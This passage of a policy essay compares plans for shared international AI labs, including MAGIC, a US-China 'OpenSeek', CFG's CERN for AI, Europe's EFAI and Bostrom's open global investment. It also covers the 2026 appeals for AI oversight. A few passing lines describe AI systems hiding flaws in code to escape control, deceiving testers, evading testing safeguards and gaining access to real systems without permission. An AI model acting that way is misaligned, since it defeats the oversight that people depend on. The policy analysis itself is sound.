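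Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to any of this. They imagine that the US and a few other countries with most of the world's advanced AI would each impose a moratorium first, and that a treaty would follow.

### A lab to end the US-China race

Goldstein and Salib are more worried about war than about accidents. If AI can give one country unassailable military dominance, the country in second place might be destroyed in a war, so it would have a strong reason to attack before the leader finished developing it.

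Proponents of a shared lab think disarmament, the usual remedy for an arms race, would fail with AI because a country that gives up frontier models also gives up the medical discoveries and economic growth those models could produce. Building fewer missiles, by contrast, frees money for things like hospitals.

AI allows a different remedy because a model is a computer file, which the leader can easily copy for its rival. If both countries always have the same best model, they have nothing to race for. A simple promise to share would not be credible, because either country could hand over a mediocre model and hide a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to create a lab so good that each can be sure it has the best AI by using the lab's models.

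They suggest merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a lab they call "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investments into it. The lab would train one base model and then adapt it separately to each country's politics and values. The countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a copy of the best model would be of little use to a country that can run only a few instances of it.

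Equal computing power would require a large sacrifice from the US. Abecassis and colleagues attribute 75% of the world's AI computing capacity to the US and 15% to China. If the two countries pooled their capacity and divided it evenly, each would have 45%, so China's share would triple and the US would lose two-fifths of its own. These figures include computers used for training, so they give only a rough idea of the transfer. US export controls have the opposite aim of restricting China's access to the most advanced chips. Goldstein and Salib reply that peace requires giving up only the chance to rule the world. This should persuade a government that fears losing the race or being attacked during it, but not one that is confident of winning safely.

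The joint lab would also leave some incentive to cheat. A secret national team could begin with everything its country's researchers had learned at OpenSeek, and would need only a modest improvement to get ahead. The best protection is that even this improvement would be hard to make, because a secret team would be short of money, chips and top researchers if both governments had really moved theirs into the joint lab. Each side would still want to inspect the other's data centres to check for a secret project, and Goldstein and Salib don't explain how that would work.

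Goldstein and Salib's lab also conflicts with MAGIC over secrecy. They welcome leaks between American and Chinese researchers, because leaks keep either country from getting ahead. Under MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues would vet research before showing it even to scientists from member countries, because they consider some of it dangerous for anyone to have. Someone drafting a charter for a lab shared by rivals would have to choose between these views before writing the security rules.

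### Which research rivals can share

Some safety research makes AI more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. A government could reasonably fear that joint safety research would strengthen its rival.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines this fear for four kinds of work. It considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. Its answers are the reasoned judgments of 22 researchers, not experimental results.

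Verification was judged favourably. It means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing a training run used, and most such checks do nothing to improve the system. But inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and a partner might hide a flaw in the checking method to fake compliance later. The suggested remedy for hidden flaws is to develop the methods in public and pay people to find weaknesses.

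Shared protocols also rated well. These are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. Writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know. Countries sometimes push standards that favour their own companies, but this is a familiar problem and doesn't give anyone a weapon.

Joint evaluations are harder because testers must draw out a model's full abilities to learn how much harm it could do, and the techniques for doing this help anyone who uses the model. For instance, telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks. A test of whether a model could attack a country's power grid might also require that country to describe the grid.

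Infrastructure is the other difficult area, and it includes the shared computing cluster that any joint lab would need. The same chips can run a safety experiment or train an AI weapon, and a partner could tamper with them. Bucknall and colleagues still don't advise rivals against building a shared cluster. A rival's progress would be easier to notice there than on its own systems, and the partners could use the cluster to test verification methods.

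The study did not separately assess alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This would be MAGIC's central task, and it may be the hardest to share safely. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if a method for matching a larger model's ability with a smaller, safer one became public, it could make the largest models much more powerful.

Rival powers have shared safety technology before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. This was possible because the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. But a safety method that changes how a model is trained is harder to separate from the model. They also note that American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other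 two countries, so a joint lab could build on existing contacts.

The US and Chinese governments seem closest on testing. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls testing models before release their strongest point of agreement. It cites a US executive order from June 2026 that sets up voluntary government access to models before their release, and rules at the Shanghai AI Lab that require tests for extreme risks. But each country is arranging to test its own models at home, and agreeing to let a rival help run the tests is much harder than agreeing that tests are necessary.

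### Lessons from the highest-security biology labs

CIGI's 2025 paper draws on Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories as a model for operating rules and decision-making. BSL-4 is the highest of four containment levels and is used for viruses such as Ebola. Staff usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply, and the lab filters its air and sterilises its waste. Identity cards, eye or hand scans and guards control who gets in, and only people with full security clearance can reach the most secure areas, according to Banker & Tradesman's *In Age of Terror Threats, BSL-4 Safety Begins With Lab Design*. The BSL-4 lab at the Wuhan Institute of Virology is also a precedent for MAGIC's separate research groups.

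Matching the precautions to the danger should work for AI too, and CIGI's four tiers do roughly this. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, which compares the main American biosafety manual with what AI labs need, supports the idea but finds it harder to apply the manual's rule that labs should use stricter safeguards than they may need when data are scarce. For a virus, that means a better suit or more ventilation, but the equivalent for an AI model is unclear.

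Biology also has tests for whether a country should have such a lab at all. The National Academies describe a policy that the US presented in 2015 to members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Under it, a country had to show, among other things, a real need for the lab, a commitment to nonproliferation, and the ability to keep the lab running. The last condition matters at least as much for AI. If members stopped paying for a joint lab after five years, the dangerous weights would still exist and fewer people would be guarding them.

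The comparison is weaker for theft. A thief can make a perfect copy of model weights and needs only computers to run it, whereas someone stealing a virus has to carry it out of the building, keep it alive and know how to grow it. Keeping the lab's machines off the internet helps, but staff still have to bring data in and take results out.

Virologists can publish what they learn while the virus stays in the freezer, but people can benefit from an AI model only if its answers leave the lab. A model trying to escape control could hide a flaw in code it wrote for people outside. Under MAGIC, the lab would release only results that staff have checked, beginning with narrow scientific work. This would be safer, but members would have to wait for the much larger sums that a general-purpose model could earn.

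The likely thieves are also different. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government help. A joint US-China lab would have that help, but from the two states that might be best at stealing. Supporters can reply that a member with legal access has less reason to steal. This is true when both countries may use a model freely, as at OpenSeek, but less so at MAGIC, where members might be able to use general-purpose models only after the lab had learned to control them.

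A joint lab might be better at hiring than a national one. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Background checks can take months or years, and a secret American project might never clear many of the researchers it wanted. A joint lab could hire them openly. But each government would have to admit people whom only the other had approved, so background checks would protect the lab much less than they protect a national BSL-4 facility.

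### Whether the lab needs a ban elsewhere

High standards inside one BSL-4 lab have not stopped other countries from building less well-governed ones. Global BioLabs (2023) found that a boom in lab construction had apparently not brought stronger oversight, and that most of the planned labs were in countries that scored relatively low on governance and stability. Similarly, dangerous AI work could continue elsewhere even if a shared lab had excellent containment.

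Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and make the moratorium part of the design. Safe systems cost more to develop and may do less, so in open competition customers would choose the unsafe ones. CIGI's third tier also depends on a ban, because a class of AI isn't reserved for the lab if companies can build it too. Forethought, too, expects most of the benefit of a shared project to come from its monopoly.

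Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint lab's superiority instead. This could work between the two governments if both kept their promises. But Google, Anthropic and Chinese companies outside the merger could still compete, and one might overtake OpenSeek. That company's home government would then have the lead that the lab was supposed to prevent. To prevent this, the two governments would have to take over these companies, restrict them or keep outspending them.

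A more modest lab would not need a ban. Researchers from rival countries could develop ways to verify training runs, write common procedures and publish the results, whatever companies were doing. Much of this work would not require the most powerful models. To study the newest systems, the researchers would need access from the companies that own them, the difficulty that Ho and colleagues raised.

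This suggests preparing verification before the rest of the lab. Verification is one of the easiest subjects for rivals to share, and any ban would depend on it. If the US and China can't check each other's training runs, neither will believe that a joint lab has a monopoly. But if they can, they might decide to limit dangerous AI directly, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes, and never open a lab. Supporters of a lab can fairly reply that a ban alone would require countries to give up the benefits of advanced AI for as long as it lasts, and that countries may be more willing to accept a ban if a lab they partly own can still pursue those benefits.

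## The case for opening a working lab now and learning from it

Forethought's plan requires the US government to change its mind, and a lab shared by rivals requires the Chinese government to do so too. A few willing countries could open a smaller lab without waiting for either government, and this might prepare them better than drafting a charter would. Officials would learn which rules work as the lab recruited scientists, divided up computing time and settled arguments about money. If a larger lab later became politically possible, governments could expand this one, which would already have trained staff and officials with some experience of governing it.

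The most detailed design for such a lab is the "CERN for AI" of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). CFG wants the lab mainly to strengthen Europe's economy and security, not to rehearse for a global project. But it also wants to lay foundations for the lab to one day build the world's most advanced AI responsibly. CFG argues that nobody can tell whether rules for admitting members work until the lab has admitted some. It would therefore include Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, partly to set a precedent for other countries outside the EU.

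### CFG's design

In its 2024 report, CFG put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, with a detailed estimate of €31.5 billion. About €13 billion would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two AI chips. Another €11.5 billion would pay for connecting, housing and cooling them. Staff would cost €4.5 billion, based on 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year. Energy and other running costs make up the remaining €2.5 billion.

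The researchers would work in one hub, and the computers would be on one to five campuses. Chips constantly exchange results during a large training run, so scattering them across every member country would slow the run too much. With five campuses, each would hold 40,000 units, which CFG thought in 2024 was enough to train models as large as those the leading companies were then developing. Countries without a campus could still take part in less sensitive research through their own universities and institutes.

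CFG's proposed lab would fund three to ten programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as AI systems with mathematically proven limits on what they can do. CFG doesn't expect Europe to beat the American companies by using the same methods. Programme directors would spend three months defending their plans to the lab's leaders and outside experts. Those who succeeded would have wide freedom to hire people and award grants for five to seven years. At least a quarter of the spending on staff and computing would go to basic research, because quicker commercial projects might otherwise absorb the money.

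The lab would have two security tiers. Universities and companies could join the lower one. In-house teams would do the research that an attacker could misuse, such as work on cybersecurity. Full members would have votes and access to both tiers, while partial members would pay less and work only in the lower one. Companies that passed screening could help pay for the lab, and those that funded a particular programme might receive some of the rights to its results.

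| Body | Who belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per country, and perhaps one from the European Commission to break ties | Appoints and can replace the executive director, sets the terms of membership, and approves major decisions on scaling up and releasing models |
| Executive director and leadership team | A director whom the board appoints, and senior staff | Run the lab from day to day and report to the board every quarter |
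| Mission Alignment Board | Independent advisers; the member board picks the first ones | Audits strategic matters, publishes parts of the audits, and plans how the lab's governance should change |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent advisers; the member board picks the first ones | Proposes when to scale up or release a model, and helps to write and enforce the safety and security rules |

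Votes on the member board would depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Changes to the lab's operations or its policy on new members could need two supermajorities, one among all full members and one among the founders. CFG leaves the founders to negotiate the exact threshold. If a member broke the rules, for example by passing on secret technology, the others could suspend its votes, cut its access to sensitive work or expel it.

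CFG would deliberately put political representatives on the board, because it thinks governments would try to influence a board of scientists anyway, but less openly. The representatives could steer money towards companies in their own countries, so CFG would give them no say in daily operations and wants to limit their influence over which programmes get funded. Company representatives would advise but not vote.

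The design also has a rule for releasing models, a matter Abecassis and colleagues leave to the founders. The lab would publish its early models openly, license riskier ones to selected companies, and keep the most dangerous ones on its own computers, where customers could use them remotely.

### What made CERN work

In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, attributes CERN's success to six features. Two of these are hard to combine in an AI lab. CERN concentrates people, money and machines in one place, so it has enough of each to solve very hard technical problems. It also temporarily brings in scientists from all over Europe, who then take what they learn back to their universities and companies, which is how countries without a particle accelerator benefit from paying for CERN's.

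The same exchange would spread useful methods to every member if the AI research were open, but it would be a security problem if the research were secret. Hausenloy and colleagues would bar scientists who leave their lab from doing similar work elsewhere, so those who returned to a member country could not use what they had learned. CFG's two tiers are a compromise that would let visiting scientists move freely through the lower tier, but the most valuable results would probably be in the upper one.

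Concentrating research at one site is also politically difficult. A Commission source told Science|Business that EU countries would struggle to agree on a central site because AI is so sensitive. The Commission's own research institute, RAISE, avoids this dispute by having no site. It has €107 million to connect existing teams and computers, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. CAIRNE considers the Commission's initiatives far too small.

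*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), by researchers at Stanford, proposes a Multilateral AI Research Institute, a more modest body than CFG's, where the United States and like-minded countries would do joint research. Such an institute could open sooner and cost much less than €30 billion. But its members would have less to fight over, so they would learn less about governing a lab that owns something dangerous.

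### The lab that Europe launched

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) together with the European Commission. The official communiqué, the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit lab for open research that is too long-term for private investors and needs more computing and engineering than universities have. The founders also hope it will keep researchers in Europe and produce new companies.

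EFAI starts with more than €1 billion. Its private partners have pledged €800 million of seed money over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The participating countries plan to contribute computing time on public machines.

| Matter | CFG's proposal | EFAI at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, and useful applications of AI | Open, non-profit research beyond today's large language models |
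| Founders | EU and neighbouring countries, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Seven EU countries |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, member countries and companies | Over €1 billion, including €800 million of private pledges over five years |
| Computers | 200,000 GB200 units of its own | 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines, for five years |
| Legal form | Joint Undertaking | European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) |

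Private partners are therefore due to provide up to four-fifths of the starting money. CFG would give companies only an advisory role, but governments may find this hard to insist on when companies provide most of the initial funding. EFAI also has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

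The lab's legal form determines who can create it and how quickly. CFG asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing models, including CERN's treaty and the European Research Council. The Good Lobby preferred a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU sets up for research partnerships with industry. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, sell what it develops, set its own salaries and include countries outside the EU. Europe's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, has this form and was operating ten months after it was proposed. A new treaty organisation like CERN would take much longer to set up.

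The comparison did not cover an EDIC, the form EFAI's founders have chosen. According to the European Commission, the founding countries apply to it to create one, and it consults a committee before issuing a decision. This suits a project that only some EU countries want. The Commission has promised to speed up EFAI's approvals, so the founders announced the lab before the legal body existed.

The Digital Commons EDIC gives some idea of the timetable for EFAI. The Commission established it in October 2025 for open-source digital infrastructure, with its own legal personality and a seat in Paris. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy founded it, and other EU countries may join at any time (European Commission, *Commission to launch Digital Commons EDIC*, 2025). Five months later it had a director, an assembly of members and its first projects (Open Future, *Digital Commons EDIC announces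 leadership and initial projects*, 2026). EFAI is supposed to start work four to seven months after its launch, but it still needs the Commission's decision first.

An earlier EDIC, joined by sixteen countries, already trains AI models in their languages. CFG puts its total budget at under €100 million, or about €6 million per country, and thinks this is far too little for competitive general-purpose models. The legal form doesn't guarantee that members will pay for what they say they want.

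EFAI's launch settles the purpose, the founders and the first contributions, and its promise of open science partly settles who may use the results. The consortium's statutes are the natural place for the rest of a charter: votes, the director's powers, security, emergency powers, exit and amendment. The founders could borrow much of this from CFG, but they would have to choose the voting thresholds themselves.

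EFAI seems to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for the world's best-funded non-profit AI lab. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the think tank CFG, urged the organisers to define a precise mission, protect sensitive research and stop relying on consensus for decisions. It expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the funding, site and leadership were still undecided that February. If EFAI is the same project, it launched at least eight months late, which is a modest delay for seven governments. They also launched it without an agreed charter, which counts against the idea that the lack of one is what holds shared labs back, at least when the lab is small and open.

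### How much a small lab can teach

A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so a hundred million GPU-hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. CFG's 200,000 units contain 400,000 chips, so EFAI would have about 3% as much computing power as CFG, and less if the public machines use older chips. This is still generous by the standards of European public research. In 2024, all eight EuroHPC supercomputers together had about 32,000 AI chips, most of them from an older generation.

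CFG estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 newer Nvidia chips. EFAI could train models of that size if its chips were equally fast and it used all its computing time, but GPT-4 was released in March 2023. If five research programmes shared the time equally, each would have about 2,300 chips.

The money is just as limited. A budget of €1 billion would employ 400 people for five years at CFG's average staff cost, with nothing left for anything else. Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run in 2028 will cost several times EFAI's starting budget. The gap will grow because EFAI's pledges are fixed, while CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 each year. At that rate, it would be 150 times as expensive after four years.

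CFG argued in its 2024 report that spending more is the cautious choice, because customers mostly pick the best models and a mediocre one may earn almost nothing. It would therefore see a lab of EFAI's size as a risky investment. This is a strong objection to a small lab that hopes to sell a general-purpose model, but a weaker one to EFAI, which plans to look for new methods and let startups develop them. CFG itself cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did very well in early 2025 with relatively little money, as evidence that the richest developer doesn't always win.

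A small lab can test some rules better than others. EFAI's members will have to agree on a director, decide which projects get computing time, and handle a country that pays late or wants more work for its own universities. A larger lab would face the same disputes, and seven governments will learn how to settle them. The German and French officials who settle them would be obvious people to ask if a bigger project became possible.

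But the most dangerous disputes would probably not arise. Nobody has much reason to steal model weights that the lab is about to publish. A host country gains little by seizing computers that amount to a small fraction of what one large company owns. The council won't have to stop a training run worth billions of dollars because a model has started to deceive its testers. EFAI could go ten years without a serious dispute over any of these, and its members still wouldn't know whether their rules would work in one.

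The lab might face these problems as it grows. In July 2026 the EU opened a call for seven "gigafactories" for AI training (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). CFG expected such centres to provide large-scale computing for the frontier initiative, so EFAI could perhaps expand without building its own campus. Its members would then need rules for sharing the machines with companies that also want them.

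### From open research to secure research

A larger lab would eventually have to keep some of its work secret. Suppose an EFAI team tested a new training method and found that it made models much better at breaking into computers. Under CFG's design, the lab's leaders would have chosen a security tier when they approved the programme. They might reasonably have chosen the lower tier, because nobody expected the result.

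Moving the work to the upper tier would be difficult. The team might already have published its code, and partners at several universities might have copies. Some of the researchers might not pass a background check, and the checks could take months. The lab would also have to move the work off any computers it shared with other users. Even then, it could protect only the team's later work, because people outside would still know whatever they had already learned.

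CFG anticipates some of this by calling for a Responsible Governance Plan that lists warning signs in advance and the changes each would bring. If models reached a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, for example, the lab might require security clearances for many more staff and centralise its work. CFG thinks the lab would have to make such changes under great pressure, so its leaders should work them out beforehand.

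Good triggers are hard to write, however. If a trigger depends on a test result, the lab has to run the test before it publishes, and somebody has to decide borderline cases. Researchers who joined because the work was open might leave if it became secret. Some countries might vote against the plan because they could lose access when the lab tightened its rules.

EFAI's founders could reduce these problems by opening a small secure wing at the start, even if it had little to do. A few dozen staff with clearances could practise moving a project into it from the open side, and the members would have to decide early whose officials do the background checks. This would cost money that a €1 billion lab may not want to spend. But it would make EFAI much better preparation for a lab at the frontier, because it would test the change that is hardest to make later.

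Openness also has advantages. Countries outside the lab have less reason to fear it if its results are public, and members have less reason to suspect one another of hiding something. Open research would also be easier to share with China than anything in Forethought's plan. If AI progress slowed, or if most useful safety research turned out not to need secrecy, EFAI might never have to make the change.

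### Whether the first rules can change

Learning from a working lab is useful only if its members can act on what they learn. But some participants will benefit from the first rules and want to keep them. A country that hosts the research hub will oppose moving it, and a company that has paid for early access to results will oppose publishing them sooner.

CFG's double supermajority could make this worse. If EFAI adopted it with a two-thirds threshold and one vote for each founder, any change would need the support of five of the seven founders. Three founders could then block a reform even if twenty later members all wanted it. CFG reasonably wants to stop newcomers from diluting the lab's mission, but the same rule would also make the founders' mistakes harder to correct.

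EuroHPC is a European example of a research body held back by early rules. According to CFG, it voluntarily adopted restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements, and unclear governance caused administrative problems. It had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. EuroHPC itself attributed the shortage to having few administrators and to the difficulty of finding specialists, according to a report by EU auditors that CFG quotes. The rules may therefore explain only part of the shortage.

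Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is a clearer case. The government founded it in 2019 with heavy administrative and financial restrictions, and removed them with a special law in December 2023. This supports starting early, because the agency's experience presumably helped show which restrictions to remove. But the correction took four years, and AI changes a great deal in that time. It also needed only one country's parliament to act, whereas changing the rules of a shared lab would need several governments to agree.

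The founders could make reform easier by writing an end date for the voting and membership rules into the statutes. EFAI's private pledges run for five years, so its members will have to find new money around the end of 2031 anyway. If the rules expired at the same time, a founder that liked them could not keep them by refusing to negotiate. Intelsat's interim agreement had no such clause, so the United States could delay without losing the interim terms.

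## The case against preparing a shared lab

All the plans described so far assume that some kind of shared lab is worth preparing. Critics argue that the effort should go to another arrangement, that a shared lab could make AI more dangerous, or that governments will not want one.

### Shares in companies instead of seats on a council

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting the rest of the world buy shares in them. Individuals, pension funds and governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest. The host government, probably the US, would set safety rules and could stop development until a company met them. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

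Open global investment (OGI) could involve several companies or just one, which Bostrom calls "AGI Corp". Governments might help AGI Corp get ahead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. Its charter would require more than corporate law usually does, for example a board that meets more often and has its own means of internal oversight. A single country might be allowed to own up to 20% of the company.

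Shares could come in three classes, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, but the other two might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom offers these numbers as an illustration and would like votes spread widely. Still, with numbers like these, voting power could differ greatly from ownership. If one share in a thousand had 1,000 votes and the rest had one each, the holders of that 0.1% of the company would have just over half the votes. The founders of AGI Corp would therefore argue about voting just as the founders of a shared lab would.

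OGI's main advantage is speed, which matters most if AGI is only a few years away. The companies, stock markets and property laws it relies on already exist, so governments would not have to negotiate a treaty or find the money. Alphabet and Meta, which both develop advanced AI, are already publicly traded. The people who run AI companies would probably rather sell shares than lose their business to a government project. If a treaty became possible later, it could reinforce an arrangement that was already working.

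Bostrom also argues that OGI would be fairer than a national project, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. An American national project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none. But this comparison doesn't count against a shared lab, because Forethought's Intelsat-based plan would score lower still, between 0.8 and 0.9, if every country qualified for its free equity and all citizens of a country benefited equally.

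Shareholders would get money, but not necessarily the technology. Bostrom concedes that the host government might restrict sales of the best systems, and that a country like China might therefore continue its own AGI project even if it owned many shares. When the US briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, a foreign investor would have kept its shares but lost access to the models. Members of a shared lab could be cut off too, but a charter could at least give them a right to the model.

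The host is also least likely to keep its promises when the companies are most valuable. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be easier to nationalise than arms manufacturers, because they would earn enormous profits while employing few people and perhaps putting many others out of work. He suggests having influential people in many countries own shares, so that they would oppose a seizure. He also suggests placing data centres abroad and giving foreign countries a joint power to shut down American ones. Governments would have to negotiate that power, so OGI would lose some of its speed.

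Some critics object on moral grounds. Founders and early investors already own much of the leading companies, and OGI would help protect the fortunes they stand to make. Anyone who thinks these people increased the risk of catastrophe by racing to build AGI will not want to reward them for it. Defenders can reply that the investors followed the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains heavily without confiscating them. They could add that a shared lab might have the same problem, since Forethought's plan is to hire the same companies and offer them equity.

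OGI therefore seems most useful as something governments could start before a shared lab is possible. Drafting a charter is still useful, because the safeguards that would make OGI trustworthy to foreigners are similar to the ones a shared lab needs.

### Inspection before research

Other critics would prepare an inspection agency first. They think AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research. A better safety method from a public lab won't help much if companies can ignore it.

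These critics distinguish three meanings of a "CERN for AI". Merging the leading companies into one lab and pausing development everywhere else would greatly improve safety, but companies and governments are very unlikely to agree to it. A new public lab that tries to catch up is more realistic, but it would probably remain two or three model generations behind and have little effect on what the leaders do. A centre for safety research would have no power over developers either. The critics would therefore begin with a treaty that sets "red lines" no developer may cross. An agency modelled on the IAEA would then check compliance.

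This argument against a small safety lab is strong if catastrophe could be only months or a few years away, but weaker if the danger is further off, because research then has time to produce results. Enforcement also depends on research, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on training runs they can't detect, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues think much of the detection technology isn't ready.

Nuclear history also doesn't fit the proposed order very well. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most of its inspections now support, took effect only in 1970. This precedent is a reason to set up AI inspectors early, even before countries agree on the red lines.

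A supporter of a shared lab can also argue that inspectors need to understand the systems they inspect. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that too few institutions can independently test and challenge frontier AI, so governments risk depending on companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. People who have trained large models would be better at noticing when a company had left something out. But national testing institutes could get much of this experience more cheaply by hiring from the companies and insisting on access to their models.

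Komaitis would build this capability in many places and link them, on the model of the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, and regional registries coordinate internet addresses, but no organisation governs the whole network. One government's withdrawal would not bring down such a system, which is an advantage over both a shared lab and a single inspection agency. The comparison is less convincing on compliance, because a network operator that ignores internet standards cuts itself off from everyone else, while an AI developer that skips a safety test gets its product out sooner.

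### How a shared lab could do harm

A well-funded shared lab could make the AI race worse. Bostrom points out that a leading developer may need to pause while its safety team tests new safeguards, and that it has less time to do this when competitors are close behind. A public lab six months behind the leader would be another such competitor, even if it were careful. Forethought's plan would speed up development more directly, by paying for much larger training runs.

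A ban on rival projects would solve this problem, but Bostrom doubts that the countries capable of building AGI would accept one. If they did, they might also agree to let one OGI company take the lead. He admits, though, that countries might be more willing to give up their programmes for a joint lab than for an American company. People who think only one AGI project should exist therefore have a good reason to keep a shared lab among the options.

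Critics also worry that a shared lab would concentrate power. When a private company develops AGI, it can refuse to build something its government wants, and the government can forbid something the company wants. Bostrom considers this double veto a protection against extreme concentrations of power. In a shared lab, the governments that set the rules would also own the developer, so the two would be less separate. Member governments could still restrain one another, a check that a national project lacks. The strength of that check depends on how votes are divided. In Forethought's plan, for example, the US could decide ordinary matters alone.

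Slow decisions are another danger. If AI improves very quickly, most of the important decisions will concern situations that nobody foresaw. Bostrom compares this to a military campaign, where commanders must use their own judgement because nobody can write regulations for every battle. A council of government representatives who must consult their capitals would be badly suited to making such decisions. The lab might also struggle to keep secrets if its staff came from many countries and some of them had diplomatic protection. CERN has not had to solve this problem, because espionage matters much less in fundamental physics.

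These criticisms partly conflict, because a lab that is too slow to reach the frontier will not put much pressure on the leaders. But both could apply to a badly designed lab. If its council could approve a larger training run by simple majority but needed two-thirds to stop one, the lab would add to the race and might then lack the votes to halt its own training.

Companies would not necessarily do better. Bostrom thinks that to oversee a fast-moving OGI company effectively, governments may need regular meetings with its leaders, perhaps attended by the president, or representatives inside the company. Some important decisions would then go through a committee anyway. Even someone who opposes a shared lab should therefore want to know who can stop a training run at short notice, and whether officials can carry out that decision. Drafting and rehearsing emergency rules for a lab would help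 answer those questions for a company too.

### What governments asked for in 2026

The objection that governments don't want a shared lab is easier to check against events. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway, Finland and other governments issued an appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an oversight body that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reached certain levels of capability.

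Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day, and Komaitis counted more than 30 by mid-October. Stanciuc's count did not include the US, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

The appeal does not mention a shared lab, and its first signatories overlap only partly with the countries that have founded one or might do so.

| Lab | Founders that signed at the launch of the appeal | Founders that did not |
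|---|---|---|
| Forethought's proposed US-led project | Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands | Britain, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United States |
| EFAI, the lab that Europe launched in December | Finland, Germany, the Netherlands | France, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland |
| Goldstein and Salib's proposed US-China lab | None | China, the United States |

A government's support for oversight is weak evidence of whether it would join a lab, so it would be a mistake to count signatures on the September appeal as support for one. Norway led the appeal but is not among EFAI's founders, and France, which helped to found a lab, was not an early supporter of the appeal.

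On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they also affirmed a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Supporters of a shared lab want wide access too, but a government can seek it by bargaining with companies instead.

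Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). President Trump had just told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

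Trump's position hurts some plans more than others. A European lab doesn't need American consent, but Forethought's plan does. The plan's licences for large training runs would be robust regulation by almost any definition, though Trump might like other parts, such as allies helping to pay for a project that the US controls. An international inspection agency has little to offer a president who opposes regulation, and it would achieve much less if it couldn't inspect American companies. So critics who call a shared lab politically unrealistic face at least as large an obstacle if they favour an inspection agency instead.

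Those who want to prepare a lab can reply that today's politics may not last. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global AI governance may become feasible only in a crisis, when doing nothing would be too harmful. If so, the lack of demand in 2026 is to be expected and doesn't show that preparation is useless.

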